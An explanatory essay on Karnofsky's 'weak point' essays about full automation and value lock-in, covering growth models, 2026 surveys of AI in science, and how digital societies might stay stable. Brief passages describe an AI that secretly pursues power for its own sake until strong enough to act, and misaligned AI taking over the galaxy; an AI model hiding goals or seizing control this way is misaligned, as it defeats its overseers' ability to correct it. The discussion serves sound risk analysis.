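# Karnofsky's two "weak point" essays on the most important century: full automation and lock-in

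## The argument that the two essays question

Holden Karnofsky published the "most important century" series of essays in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that the 21st century could be the most important one humanity ever has, because advanced AI could speed up science and technology enormously and bring on a deeply unfamiliar future much sooner than most people expect. In his summary of the series, *The "most important century" blog post series*, he explained that he wrote the essays either to draw more attention to the idea or to get criticism that might change his mind.

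That autumn, Karnofsky responded to criticism with two supplementary essays on what he considered the weakest points of his case. *Weak point in "most important century": full automation* appeared on 28 October 2021, and *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* followed on 11 November. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. He now works at the AI company Anthropic, where, according to Harvard's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, he concentrates on designing its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments.

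In *"Most important century" series: roadmap* (2021) Karnofsky laid the argument out post by post. Without the supporting material it comes to four claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. AI that can do essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress will probably arrive this century. Karnofsky calls it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".
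2. PASTA would set off an explosion in science and technology.
3. The explosion would soon lead to a world that humans as we know them no longer run. Digital people (conscious minds running as software) might run it instead, or misaligned AI (powerful AI with goals of its own that conflict with human ones), or something equally strange.
4. Whatever then runs the world could spread through the galaxy and build a civilization that stays stable for billions of years.

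In the full automation essay, Karnofsky questions the step from the first claim to the second, since a few slow jobs that AI could not take over might hold back all the rest. In the lock-in essay, he questions the word "stable" in the fourth claim but does not question the other half of that claim, the spread through the galaxy.

### PASTA

Karnofsky introduced PASTA in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (10 August 2021). His broader subject was transformative AI, which he defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. PASTA is one kind of AI that would have this effect. Karnofsky chose it partly to avoid the debates over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the whole range of human mental abilities, since PASTA could be narrower. A collection of systems that excelled at designing experiments and factories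 would qualify even if it could not write good jokes.

To show how this might come about, Karnofsky starts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. It began with random moves, and after each game the training process slightly adjusted the connections in its artificial neural network based on who had won. He then imagines a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". The moves include downloading papers, adding notes to a file, writing instructions for new experiments and designing manufacturing processes, and a panel of human judges scores how much progress results.

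Karnofsky calls this version wildly impractical and offers it only as a first intuition. He expected a messier process in which companies would train different AIs for different jobs, such as writing papers or criticizing blueprints. Other AIs would learn to judge the results, one checking papers for original ideas and another for errors, and "manager" AIs would assign the work. Each type of system might have its own customers, and companies might have different reasons to improve each one. At some point the systems together might be able to do everything in science and technology that used to require a person, which would make them PASTA even if nobody had set out to build it.

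The second claim, the explosion, rests on a feedback loop. Karnofsky argues that for most of economic history, more food meant more people, more people meant more ideas, and more ideas meant more food. In a toy example from his summary of the series, eight people have eight ideas, and each idea multiplies the food supply by 1.5. Eight units of food become 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205, which feeds 205 people, who have 205 ideas. Taken literally, the next round would multiply the food by about 10³⁶, so the example illustrates only the shape of the process. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when extra resources began to make people richer without increasing the population, and the supply of new ideas stopped accelerating.

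PASTA would restore the loop, with software in place of people. More resources would buy more computers, the computers would run more copies of PASTA, and the copies would have more ideas, including ideas for making PASTA better and cheaper. Some copies could be temporary, and copies could run at different speeds. In Karnofsky's account, the AI of 2021 did not start this loop because humans still did part of the work of innovation, and the number of humans grows slowly. He adds in the summary that standard models of economic growth imply that productivity would head to infinity this century if some technology could *fully* automate innovation. He returned to the word "fully" in October.

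PASTA also leads to one of the possible new rulers in the third claim. If developers build it by trial and error, as they built AlphaZero, they may know very little about what goes on inside it. Karnofsky imagines a system that earns a good score whenever it gains control of more electric power, because advancing technology often has that result. The system might end up pursuing the power for its own sake. Its makers would see no difference between this goal and the intended one until the system was strong enough to act on it.

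### Digital people

The other candidate, digital people, is harder to imagine. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, published on 27 July 2021, Karnofsky asks the reader to picture a computer simulation of a specific person in a virtual environment. The simulated person gets virtually hungry, notices the virtual weather and deals with a virtual inbox, just as the original would. The most direct route would be mind uploading, the simulation of a particular human brain. Karnofsky also counts software beings quite unlike us, provided we could properly think of them as humanity's descendants. He considered the technology almost certainly feasible, and PASTA could deliver it quickly by vastly accelerating science.

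Anything that can be done to software, such as copying it, could be done to a person who exists as software. Someone stuck on a problem could make hundreds of copies of themselves, have each try a different approach, and then make many copies of the one that succeeded. The world economy has doubled every few decades over the past century, and Karnofsky thinks the ability to copy people could make it double every year or every month, until it reached physical limits.

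He also suggests that digital people might run thousands or millions of times faster than biological ones. At a thousand times, a year's work would take a little under nine hours of ordinary time, and at a million times about half a minute. They could run slowly to save money. A temporary copy could finish a task at high speed and then retire to a pleasant virtual life on very little computing power, which might make people more willing to create such copies.

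Programmers would also control a digital person's surroundings, generating everything that the person sees, hears and feels. In a well-run virtual world, nobody would have to fall ill or go hungry, and physical assault could be impossible because the signals for a punch would never reach the victim. But whoever owned the server could instead experiment on the inhabitants or force them to work. The idea of lock-in comes from the possibility that a ruler with this control could have the software undo any change the ruler disliked.

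Digital people could live anywhere a computer can run. Energy and raw materials for computers are abundant throughout the galaxy, so Karnofsky expects digital people to settle space far more easily than biological humans could. He took much of this picture from *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a world of uploaded minds, although he doubts that a real world of digital people would much resemble the one in the book.

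Karnofsky assumes throughout that digital people would be conscious. Elsewhere in the series he argues that an accurate and detailed enough simulation of a human would be conscious for the same reasons that humans are. The blog post *Digital people: biology versus silicon* questions this view. The economic part of the argument does not depend on whether he is right, because an unconscious copy of a good engineer would still do good engineering. But whether a galaxy full of digital people would contain anyone whose life could go well or badly does depend on it.

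### Two meanings of "most important", and the odds in 2021

Karnofsky uses the title phrase in two senses, which he separates in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*.

In the first sense, this century is the most important one *for humanity* because it is our last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something else. If digital people come first, the earliest of them could multiply and work too fast for ordinary humans to follow, so much could depend on who they were and the conditions they started in. If AI systems spread through the galaxy in pursuit of their own objectives, anything like humanity might permanently lose the chance to be in charge.

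This sense leaves room for equally dramatic events later. Karnofsky remarks that the most important century for chimpanzees may have been a past one, perhaps the one in which humans started to emerge. Earlier human centuries also influenced the coming transition, but he argues that their effects on it were too chaotic for anyone to predict, while people who live close to the transition have a better chance of steering it.

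In the second sense, which he thinks is less likely to hold, this is the most important century *for all intelligent life in our galaxy*. For this to be true, the new main force in the world would have to create highly stable civilizations, with their values locked in, that fill the galaxy for billions of years. Enough of that lock-in would also have to happen this century.

Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, put numbers on all this on 17 August 2021:

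| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI, in the form of something like PASTA, by 2036 | more than 10% |
| The same by 2060 | about 50% |
| The same by 2100 | about two-thirds |
| Given that, humans soon stop being the main force in world events (first meaning) | at least 50% |
| Given both, the new main force *will be able* to create a stable, galaxy-wide civilization lasting billions of years (second meaning) | at least 50% |

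Multiplying the probabilities in the table gives about 33% (2/3 × 1/2) for the first meaning and half of that, about 17%, for the second. Both results are minimums because both conditional probabilities are minimums. In the same essay, Karnofsky puts his overall odds across the two meanings at 15–30%, which looks like these two results rounded down. He did not intend any of these figures to be precise.

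The bottom row gives the odds that a civilization will be *able* to make itself stable for billions of years. The second meaning, as he defines it, also requires that somebody use that ability, and soon. Its probability should therefore be somewhat lower than the table suggests, unless one thinks that any civilization able to lock itself in would do so.

The dates in the first three rows are based largely on two sources, which Karnofsky includes in a table of forecasts on Cold Takes. One is a survey of AI researchers, which implied roughly a 20% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, although researchers who were asked the question in slightly different words gave much later dates. The other is the "biological anchors" method, which estimates how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, and when somebody could afford it. It gave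 more than 10% by 2036, 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100.

Forecasts have changed a good deal since then. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate released on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. This isn't quite the event Karnofsky was forecasting, but even Erdil's lower figure, which covers only the two years or so after the debate, is double the minimum that Karnofsky gave for 2036.

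The claim that we live in the most important century is unlikely at the outset because there are so many centuries, and Karnofsky says that something close to this argument was his biggest source of hesitation. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on what counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, the starting odds that any given century is the most important one are between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, they are below 1 in 10 million.

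He answers that a very long future would make our position unusual, since we would be among the earliest humans, living near the point at which a galaxy-wide civilization either starts or doesn't. If there is a 10% chance that it starts within the next 10,000 years, the chance averages about 1 in 1,000 for each of those 100 centuries. By his own reckoning, this is still about a hundred times lower than his estimates, and he relies on other evidence to close the gap: the extraordinary economic growth of the last two centuries, the youth of AI as a field, and the forecasts themselves.

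Lock-in affects only the bottom row of the table. If no society, digital or otherwise, can ever fix its own character permanently, the second meaning fails, but the first keeps its one-in-three chance. Both meanings would fail if the second claim in the chain, that PASTA would cause an explosion, were false, so Karnofsky ranked full automation as the more serious of his two weak points.

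## Whether automating almost everything is enough

In the full automation essay, Karnofsky assumes that AI able to automate *everything* behind scientific progress would cause the explosion. He then considers AI that could automate only 99% of it. For example, AI systems might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulators to approve them. The last 1% might then become a bottleneck that limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the other steps become, and growth might fall far short of what he described. Lack of trust could have the same effect, since an AI intellectually capable of a job can't contribute if people won't let it do the work.

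Another difficulty is that an AI doing everything a human scientist does would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. A trial that follows patients for five years to see whether a drug prevents heart attacks takes five years no matter who designed it.

The objection also weakens the forecasts behind his dates. He relies on a survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Machines that literally fitted this description would be enough for an explosion, but the respondents may have pictured something slightly weaker. The results give some reason to suspect this. The survey asked some researchers about every *task* and others about every *occupation*. The combined forecast reached 50% after about 45 years for tasks and about 122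 years for occupations, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation.

### What the last one percent can cost

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives a feel for the size of the problem. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Nobody has measured what share of science as a whole AI could speed up, but suppose for illustration that it is 99%. If AI does that part 10 times faster, research as a whole goes about 9 times faster. If AI does it 1,000 times faster, research goes about 91 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make research more than 100 times faster, because the other 1% would take as long as before.

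A hundredfold speed-up would fit a century of progress into a year, so that ceiling would be high enough for Karnofsky's argument. But *f* has to be a share of elapsed time, and a list of tasks is a poor way to estimate that. If waiting for experiments takes up half the time, the ceiling is a twofold speed-up, and a century of progress takes at least fifty years.

Amdahl's law leaves no room to vary how well plentiful work of one kind makes up for scarce work of another. A biologist with little laboratory time might, for example, use a great deal of simulation to pick the one experiment most worth running. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

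Y = [a × H^ρ + (1 − a) × M^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *Y* is research output per year, *H* is the human input, *M* is the machine input and *a* is the weight on the human part. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Start with *H* and *M* both equal to 1, so that *Y* is 1 as well, and then let *M* grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, the machine term shrinks to nothing, and *Y* levels off at a^(1/ρ). With a weight of 1% on the human input, the ceilings are:

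| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | ρ | Most that unlimited AI can multiply output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9 | about 1.7 times |
| 0.2 | −4 | about 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | −1 | 100 times |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 100 million times |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | no ceiling |

When the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Automating 99% of the work could produce a threefold speed-up or a hundred-million-fold one, depending on how replaceable the other 1% is.

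People whose work was automated could also move to the work that still needed humans. If this raised the human input a hundredfold, each ceiling in the table would rise a hundredfold too, and the 3.2 would become about 316. The extra people would help a lot with reviewing applications, or with laboratory work that many people can do in parallel, but they couldn't speed up a cell culture that needs three weeks to grow.

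*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, builds this kind of formula into a theory of growth. In its model, production requires many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and spending shifts to tasks that are still expensive, much as agriculture's share of the economy shrank while farms became more productive. Even if machines took over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so that the automated share approached 100%, the economy might still grow steadily rather than explosively, because the weak links, tasks that are essential but hard to improve, limit growth.

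But when the same economists let machines do *all* the work of producing ideas, some versions of the model reach infinite output in finite time. Karnofsky appeals to results like these in his summary of the series. His critics can appeal to the results for partial automation without disputing how good AI will get at 99% of the work.

### A short list of industries

Karnofsky concedes most of this. He agrees that his conclusions need extreme automation, with at most a small set of tasks left to humans. He also admits that he has not explained how each research activity, including running experiments and waiting for them, could happen quickly without people.

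Karnofsky replies that extreme automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers where energy and metal are abundant.

Karnofsky had already sketched how such a loop would run in a footnote to his essay on digital people, and the steps are the same for AI. A computer takes metal, a design, a factory and energy:

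- Robots could, in principle, do all the mining.
- AI could do the design work, which he takes to be a major part of the cost of computing, without leaving the computer.
- Robots could run the factories as well.
- Better designs and robot-run factories would make solar panels cheaper, and with them energy.

Each new computer then runs more AI, which improves the designs again and directs more robots. When materials or room run short on Earth, probes take the process into space. Karnofsky grants in the footnote that digital people might be poor at jobs, such as cutting hair, that depend on a human body or on meeting biological humans in person. He does not think this would matter much, because making computers does not require such jobs.

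The loop could give misaligned AI dangerous amounts of material and energy without any further scientific advance. Digital people are harder to get, because understanding how a brain works takes more than a huge supply of computers. Karnofsky says AI would also need to make neuroscience "virtual", either by running virtual experiments or by learning much faster from real ones, or else find some other way to create digital descendants of humanity. His reply therefore works better for misaligned AI than for digital people. Cheap solar panels do not speed up experiments on living brains, which are the kind of slow step the objection is about.

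Even for computers and robots, the list looks short only because each heading covers many requirements. An advanced chip depends on very pure chemicals, on some of the most complicated machines ever made, and on a factory that takes years to build. A mine or a solar farm usually needs a permit. The first robots have to come from factories that people still run. So the loop removes many human steps, but it also moves the bottleneck from the laboratory to factories, materials and planning offices.

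A slow step doesn't necessarily prevent explosive growth, though. The term often means growth of more than 30% a year, and an economy growing at 30% doubles about every 2.6 years. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, estimated how fast physical production might grow once AI had taken over all cognitive work. They argued that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. After that, robot factories using today's physical technology could build copies of themselves about once a year. Even if copying took two years, growth would still exceed 30% a year. But this is an estimate about engineering, and a government could stop even growth this fast by refusing to license the mines.

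Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, doubt that the explosion would come from research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argued that automating research and development alone would raise output much less than automating labour in general. New technology also depends on infrastructure, tools, and workers who help to test it and put it to use. If so, a country's worth of brilliant AI scientists would have a disappointing effect on an otherwise unchanged economy. Part of this criticism does not apply to Karnofsky's list, because it includes mining and manufacturing, but including them means that the list requires much more than automated science.

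Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had earlier reviewed the wider dispute in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They considered nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible once AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but thought high confidence in it was not yet justified, partly because the strength of regulation and the physical limits on production were still open questions.

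Karnofsky expected closer study to support his view, partly because AI would have to automate only a limited range of activities. He also relied on many conversations, judging how informed the different parties were and how much sense they made. He says this method is less reliable than a detailed account of which activities AI could take over.

It is also hard for an outsider to use, because informed people disagree so much. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the "biological anchors" report behind some of Karnofsky's dates, says that experts' estimates of AI's impact differ by a factor of 1,000. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of an interview with her, each side has a story about why the other is systematically wrong.

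### Karnofsky in 2025

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky discussed the narrower case of AI automating AI research. This case should be favourable to his argument, because the experiments run on computers and nobody has to wait for cells to grow. The main constraint is computing power.

Karnofsky imagined an AI company that hires a million fast-running clones of its few dozen best researchers but gets no more chips. Some people expect little to happen, because the chips would still limit how many ideas the company could test in training runs. Karnofsky thinks this can't be entirely right. AI companies badly want more top researchers, and Meta was making enormous offers for them at the time, which would be odd if talent without extra chips were useless. A company with a million researchers would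 also reorganise around them and look for improvements that don't need long training runs.

The offers are good evidence that one more researcher helps. But the size of the explosion depends on how much the millionth extra researcher would help, and the offers are much weaker evidence about that.

Karnofsky seems to recognize the strength of this argument. He gave even odds that, if AI matched human researchers in this field, the next six to twelve months would bring at least as much progress as several earlier years. A few minutes later he gave the same odds for a much stronger result, a "godlike superhuman intelligence" within a year, so the 50% is clearly a rough figure. He was confident only that there would be some acceleration. Even if AI research on AI produced no progress, he would still worry about automated research in weapons and robot manufacturing.

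His host, Rob Wiblin, also pointed out that the number of human researchers has grown enormously over the past fifty years without a matching acceleration in progress, probably because the easy discoveries came first. Karnofsky agrees that ideas get harder to find. Galileo could learn basic physics by rolling balls down a slope, whereas physicists now need giant colliders. He expects AI to add far more researchers than the past fifty years did, enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. But the collider example fits this argument poorly, because a million extra physicists would still have to wait for the same machine until someone built another.

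### Working scientists in 2026

AI is now good enough and common enough in laboratories for researchers to look for these bottlenecks directly. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. They sorted all three by the same list of scientific tasks to see which tasks AI was doing. On average, the scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

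Work then piled up at the later stages. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, toward work such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one. Of those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

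These are people's own estimates, and Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the team recruited its scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The gain is modest in any case, since saving seven hours in a 40-hour week is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. The survey fits the bottleneck objection well, although the bottleneck has already moved once and may move again.

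Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports an experiment with social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. The researchers gave 400 of them free access to Claude Code for two months and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may not have reached that stage. The control group also used AI, with 35% using it for analysis compared with 42% of those with free access. We can't tell from the trial what would happen if AI took over the whole job, but those with free access started more projects without, so far, finishing more papers.

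The AI companies' own records show how uneven the use is. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, and the scientists clarified, checked or revised the output after about a third of their requests. Even so, 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

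Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude and includes scenarios for how much AI could accelerate research. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gives some of the figures. Scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks least suited to AI, which includes most physical work. In statistics and computer science, AI's current abilities could roughly double research output, and automating every non-physical step could multiply it by up to 15 or 16. These are scenarios, not forecasts, for fields with hardly any laboratory work. By Amdahl's law, a ceiling of 16 means that about 6% of the work would remain unautomated.

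Mathematics has moved much faster. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In September, AI solved one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems, according to Quanta Magazine.

Von Hippel (2026), in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, recounts how he challenged AI companies to do an exceptionally heavy calculation from his old field in theoretical physics, and Claude did it within about a month. He chose a problem that physicists knew how to solve in principle, so that success would not depend on a lucky idea.

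None of these results needed a physical experiment. Hall explains that formal rules are enough to check a proof, but checking a prediction about a protein requires making the protein and testing it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built fully virtual automated labs, told Hall that real-world automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that anything involving animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

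Research may still need a human step even when no laboratory is involved. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes building a toolkit for exact calculations with Claude, which then found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first the connections were often correct but not very interesting scientifically, and Schwartz had to bring in experts from those fields to steer the work toward questions they cared about. Choosing a good question may take little of the time spent on research, but a million AI scientists with poor judgement about what matters would produce many correct but useless results.

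Testing an idea in Karnofsky's four industries takes longer than checking a proof but less time than a drug trial. Engineers have to build a new solar cell or robot arm before they can test it, but they don't have to try it on patients and wait five years. Neuroscience is much closer to the drug trial. The evidence from laboratories therefore counts more against digital people arriving early than against misaligned AI having a great many machines to use.

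## How a digital society could stop changing

Karnofsky's fourth claim is that if the explosion happens and digital people or AI systems end up running the world, they could build a civilization that stays stable for billions of years. No human society has come close to that, although many emperors and dictators had enormous power and would have liked to keep things as they were forever. In the lock-in essay, Karnofsky asks why none of them succeeded.

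Karnofsky uses "lock-in" to mean that key features of society, such as who rules or which ideology dominates, stay fixed indefinitely. The opposite is "dynamism", in which these features change over decades, centuries or millennia. He identifies five internal causes of dynamism that technology might remove. A sixth, attack from outside, looks harder to remove, and he treats it separately.

### Five causes of change

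Societies change partly because rulers die. A ruler can pass power to a child or an ally, but a lot changes in the handover, and there would be a great many handovers in a billion years. Digital people need not age, and Karnofsky thinks advanced science could probably stop ageing in biological people too.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first published in 2022, reports conflicting evidence on how much difference this would make. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

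Sandberg and Caplan could both be right. Sandberg's figure suggests that most dictators lose power before they can die of old age. A hypothetical ruler with a 10% chance each year of being overthrown and a 2% chance of dying of old age would reign for a little over eight years on average, and a cure for ageing would lengthen that only to ten. If overthrow were already impossible, the average reign would be 50 years, and the same cure would remove the limit altogether. Caplan's two regimes were good at suppressing rivals, so the deaths of their leaders mattered more. The same arithmetic applies to all five causes of change, so a society that removes four of them will still change as fast as the fifth allows.

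New generations also replace old ones and bring new values, which Karnofsky considers a big driver of change so far. Without death, and with extreme productivity, a population might quickly grow to the most its territory could support, and its membership might hardly change after that.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes another way to the same result in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Most new beings will probably be AIs, and their makers will be able to choose what the AIs want. Each generation could then pass its values to the next unchanged, even if its members chose to die. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to be loyal. MacAskill also worries that moral progress could end without a dictator. If it depends on new people forming their own views, parents and AI companies could end it just by passing on the views of their time.

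Karnofsky calls the third cause "chaos", meaning that governments can see and control only some of what goes on in their territory. Technology has already extended that control, and whoever owns the server of a virtual world could monitor everything in it. For a society that still includes biological humans, Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning a loyal AI to watch each person full-time. When they wrote, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. That is far more than the average person in the world produces in a year, but they note that the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade.

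Natural events, such as changes in the climate, are the fourth cause. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently ruining humanity this century. At a constant rate, there would be roughly a thousand such disasters in a billion years, so a society as fragile as ours could not expect to last that long. A digital society would be much tougher. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by filling the air with dust, which blocks the sun and kills plants. But computers could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. The society would eventually have to leave Earth, because the sun will make it uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years.

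The last cause of change is the search for improvement. Most governments today don't want to stop change, because they see their job as making people's lives better. Karnofsky replies that improvement has to slow down eventually, and that a government with little left to improve and far more control than today's governments might prefer to keep what it has. Running out of things to invent would also end the upheavals that inventions cause, such as the spread of Protestantism with the help of the printing press.

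This is the least convincing of his five answers. For the other four causes, technology gives a government the power to stop change, but here the government must also want to stop it. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal they could never revise. They also point out that people who aren't tyrants can want permanence. Many groups would like to ban certain weapons forever, and a libertarian group might want to guarantee individual freedom permanently.

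### A world that resets itself

Karnofsky's most vivid example deals with all five causes at once. The builder of a virtual environment saves a copy of it, including the people inside, and lists the features to protect. Karnofsky's July essay on digital people gives two examples, who is in power and which religion is dominant. Software monitors those features and, if one changes, restores the whole community to the saved state. In a milder version, it restores only the protected feature and lets everything else continue.

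After a full reset, nobody inside would remember what had happened. A reform movement could win many times without knowing it had won before. Even unanimous agreement would not help the inhabitants, because their success would trigger the reset.

Karnofsky calls lock-in "a scary possibility by default", but he can imagine good versions, such as permanent protection of human rights. Software that could keep a tyrant in power could also undo any attempt to bring back slavery. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution resists all changes except those made through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They also warn that repeatedly resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, whatever the purpose.

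The software would also have to detect forbidden changes. It could easily detect a new ruler, but it would have much more trouble with a religion that kept its name and buildings while its followers' beliefs gradually changed. Somebody or something would have to judge when it had stopped being the same religion.

### Keeping the saved copy intact

A reset also restores any errors in the stored copy, and stored data decays. Computers handle this with digital error correction, which stores data redundantly so that they can detect and reverse random errors. The simplest method is to store every bit several times and regularly reset all the copies to the value most of them have.

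Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping on any given day, flips are independent, and the computer takes its majority vote once a day. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if two flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance of an error is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 in a trillion. A billion years has about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, which gives roughly one error per bit. The table repeats the calculation for more copies and for a store of 10¹⁵ bits, or about 125 terabytes.

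| Copies of each bit | Flips needed on the same day | Expected errors per bit in a billion years | Expected errors in the whole store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | about 1 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 3 | about 4 in a million | about 4 billion |
| 7 | 4 | about 1 in 80 billion | about 13,000 |
| 9 | 5 | about 5 in 10¹⁷ | about 0.05 |

Keeping three copies of the data would leave it little better than random, while keeping nine would give about a 95% chance of preserving every bit.

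Real memory is much more reliable than this. In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, one of the three authors started from a measured error rate of about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. At that rate, five copies would have a 99.99% chance of keeping a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) intact for a billion years. To guard against accidents such as earthquakes, the author added five separate sites, assuming that each had a 0.1% chance of being lost on any given day and could be replaced within a day. There would then be a 99.96% chance that at least one site was working at all times over the billion years. The whole system would need 25 times the original storage. A society that stored all its data this way might fall behind its rivals, but it could use the method only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

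All these figures assume that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the copies need to be at separate sites, but a worldwide war could destroy all the sites together. Error correction also doesn't protect against deliberate change. If somebody with access rewrites most of the copies, the next vote will spread the new version to the rest.

The majority vote also doesn't prevent changes that come from correct processing. A mind that changes its goals because it learned something hasn't suffered a hardware error, so there is nothing for the vote to fix.

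### Minds that keep learning

For the technical side of his claim, Karnofsky relied on informal notes by Riedel, a physicist who had worked at Open Philanthropy. Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, argued that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) with stable goals can exist, it could fix those goals permanently, and the goals could then largely determine what happens in the accessible universe. According to Formation Research's *What is Lock-In*, Riedel defined values as locked in when the world's single top-level decision-maker is an AGI whose values do not change over time.

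Much depends on that last condition, and *AGI and Lock-in* largely tries to show how someone could meet it. The first task is to record the values in enough detail. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse remark in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries, partly because people can copy a text unchanged. But nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they think of a new technology. An institution could get answers to such questions if it stored whole minds, which might be simulations of its founders' brains or AI systems that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant.

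When a hard case came up, the institution would restart one of these stored judges from its original state, so that no later experience could have changed its views. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret the constitution. But a judge from the distant past would have to learn about the present before ruling on the case, and what it learned could change its values.

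Finnveden and colleagues propose several precautions against this kind of value drift:

- The institution could wake many copies of the judge, give them the facts in different orders, and let them compare their conclusions.
- Copies that knew less could question those that knew more, and raise the alarm if the latter had come to want something the original would have rejected.
- AI systems doing routine work could go back to a tested state often, under supervisors that saw only the results.
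- If some argument kept corrupting the judges, the institution could stop its systems from hearing it. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and even technology.

The cross-checking works like error correction for minds, but the assumption that errors are independent is much harder to defend here. In the online discussion, a commenter imagined a civilization that had locked in the goal of maximizing pleasure. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new design would yield twice as much. The argument is wrong, but a flaw in how all the civilization's AIs reason leads them to accept it. A vote among nine copies of such a mind would be unanimous. Changing the order of the facts would catch only mistakes that depend on the order.

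The author replied that a very conservative civilization could limit nearly all its AIs to narrow jobs and let none of them do anything like philosophy, although this seemed a bad idea. The commenter doubted that a civilization could stop philosophy while keeping technology, since new technology often raises philosophical questions. The commenter also thought the potential loss of value mattered more than feasibility, because the only workable form of lock-in might waste 99% of what the future could be worth.

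Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and surviving disruption solid, but they are less certain that anyone can give an AI the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate unwanted drift.

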